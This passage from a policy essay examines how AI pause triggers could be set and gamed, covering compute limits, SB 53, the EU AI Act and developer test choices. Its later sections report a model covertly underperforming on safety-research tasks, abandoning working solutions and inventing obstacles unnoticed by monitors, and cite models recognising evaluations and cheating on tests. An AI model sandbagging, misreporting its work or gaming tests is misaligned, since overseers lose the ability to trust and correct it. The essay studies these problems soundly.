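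Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise pauses. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, have one auditor test everyone's models, or follow a legal requirement. A private agreement among competitors to stop work may break antitrust law, which exists partly to prevent rivals from jointly holding back products. A shared auditor could reduce this problem, because developers would not have to negotiate with one another each time.

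The scheme does not define what counts as failing. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but they also wanted to avoid missing any dangerous model. They did not say how to balance the two. In an expert survey they cite, 93% of 51 respondents thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Each respondent could decide what "sufficiently" meant, so they agreed less than the figure suggests.

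Linking the developers also makes false alarms more likely, much as repeated looks at the data do in a trial. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 2% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one needless pause across the industry in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The developers would probably want a second test before everyone stopped. This would reduce false alarms only to the extent that the second test did not repeat the mistakes of the first, and dangerous work could continue while they waited.

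### Limits on training compute

Computing power is easier to measure than danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set number of operations. They rejected safety tests as the main trigger because a test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. Regulators can also apply a compute limit before a model exists.

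This is the most mechanical of the three designs. Chips could have built-in limits or need a licence to keep working, and a registry could record who owns them. Governments would also control chip production and exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready and that the scheme would need international agreement.

The same number of operations produces better models as training methods improve, so a fixed limit goes out of date. One estimate from the research group Epoch AI is that the computing power needed for a given result from early-stage training halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need between a third and a fortieth as many two years later. To keep the same models out of reach, a regulator would have to lower the limit to match, without knowing where in that range the true figure lay.

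Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using a broad set of tests. If a new model matched the previous best with less computing power, the panel would lower the limit. The halt would be automatic, but each revision of the limit would require judgment, and companies would have a strong interest in the result. To set the limit, the panel would use as evidence the tests that Al Ramiah and colleagues thought too unreliable to trigger a halt.

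### What the laws fix and leave open

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but the developer decides which model abilities would make such an incident likely enough to matter.

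SB 53 therefore uses a precise number to decide whom it covers but sets no threshold at which work must stop. If a company's published framework includes a pause trigger, the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation of it. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down covered models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger.

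The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, one that could spread widely across the EU, but the developer can argue otherwise. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define the level of risk they will accept, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

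| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who defines unacceptable risk | Developer, within a legal definition of catastrophe | Developer, under criteria it sets in advance |
| Who first decides whether to proceed | Developer | Developer |
| Government's main power afterwards | Financial penalties | Fines; can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

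The European promise has the form of a binding boundary, since a developer that finds the risk unacceptable may not proceed. But the developer has discretion over that finding, because it wrote the criteria and applies them itself. The European Commission has more power than California to question the developer's finding, and under the Act's timetable it could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

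Both laws allow for revision. The Commission can update the European threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The thresholds will need regular review. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the computing power behind leading models grew about 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or roughly 4.5 times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs go from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 18 months.

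### How developers can shift a measurement

If a high score can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to keep the score low. Karnofsky described pressure inside Anthropic not to declare a threshold crossed. A developer that runs its own tests can yield to that pressure without falsifying anything.

The choice of test setup can greatly change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher score. If a score of 80% had been the trigger for a pause, the company would have had a defensible reason to report the lower one.

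Results from a danger test can vary in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 56% failure rate on the test based on the Hugging Face break-in, while the announcement of Astra reports 48% for the same model on a similar test. Slight differences between the tasks could explain the gap, but a pause rule with a 50% threshold would be triggered by the first result and not the second.

A model may also fail because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or a clumsy prompt. METR tries several setups on a small group of tasks before its main test, then checks whether the model reached the limit on how much work it could do. A developer that wanted a low score could do less of this. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since nobody can prove that a better setup existed until someone finds it.

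A developer can also game a trigger through timing, by testing an early version of a model or finishing a training run before the next test is due. It can also propose a new threshold with a particular model in mind, much as Veru's late cut to its sabizabulin trial made the boundary easier to cross. A compute limit is harder to game in these ways because an inspector can log operations as they accumulate. But a developer can train just below the limit and then improve the model's results by letting it work longer on each problem.

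### Models that change their own scores

Unlike a drug, a model can also affect the measurement itself. Testers cannot blind a capable model the way a trial blinds its patients and doctors, because the model has to read the test material.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making models more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

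The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The result shows that a leading model's score can depend on what the work appears to be for, without the model or its monitors revealing the difference. It does not show that Astra hides its abilities from evaluators, because the tasks were research assignments, not tests of dangerous ability.

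A drop of that size could delay a time-horizon trigger. A fall from 16% to 10% cuts the odds of success by about 42%. If a model's odds fell by the same proportion on every METR task, and β were 0.6, its measured horizon would fall by about 60%. A model with a true horizon of 333 hours would then be measured at about 135 hours. At the current pace, the halt would come nearly five months late.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could also distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. METR (2025) judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was strategically underperforming, but found many cases of cheating.

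Cheating, by contrast, raises the score, because a model that finds a shortcut appears to have an ability it lacks. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs and rescores them. The people who produce the horizon must therefore already decide whether a success was genuine, and under a pause trigger they would also have to decide whether a failure was genuine. Since no formula settles either question, an independent body could apply the two-month rule with no discretion over the consequence and still need a great deal of discretion over the measurement.

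Compute limits avoid this problem because a model's behavior in a test can't change how many operations were used to train it. But they do so by measuring something only loosely related to danger. Triggers that are easier to protect from the model's influence also seem to be less informative about what it can do.

### Whether judgment is easier to manipulate

Defenders of mechanical triggers can accept all of this and reply that discretion is no safer. A company that can choose a favourable test can also choose a favourable argument, which is harder to detect afterwards. If the policy only requires executives to find the risk acceptable, those who want to continue do not need to get around a numerical limit. And if a model underperforms on tests, people exercising judgment would also underestimate the risk, because they rely on many of the same results.

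METR's horizons give this reply some support. METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could redo the calculations and find weaknesses in the numbers. By contrast, when METR assessed the pace of research inside Anthropic, the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot try for themselves.

METR has to keep some of its tasks private. If it released them all, developers could train models on them, and the scores would stop measuring general ability. But when tasks are private, only METR can find some of the errors. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and asked METR for the data. Assigning tasks that way could distort even the doubling time.

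The reply is convincing when an independent body chooses the tests, runs them on unreleased models and publishes enough for others to repeat the analysis. It is much weaker when the developer supplies the score, because a precise number can make a discretionary decision look like a measurement. Even METR's record comes from years when developers wanted their models to score well and had reason to help evaluators get the best performance from them. A pause trigger would reverse that incentive, and nobody has seen how well the measure works when a high score stops the work.
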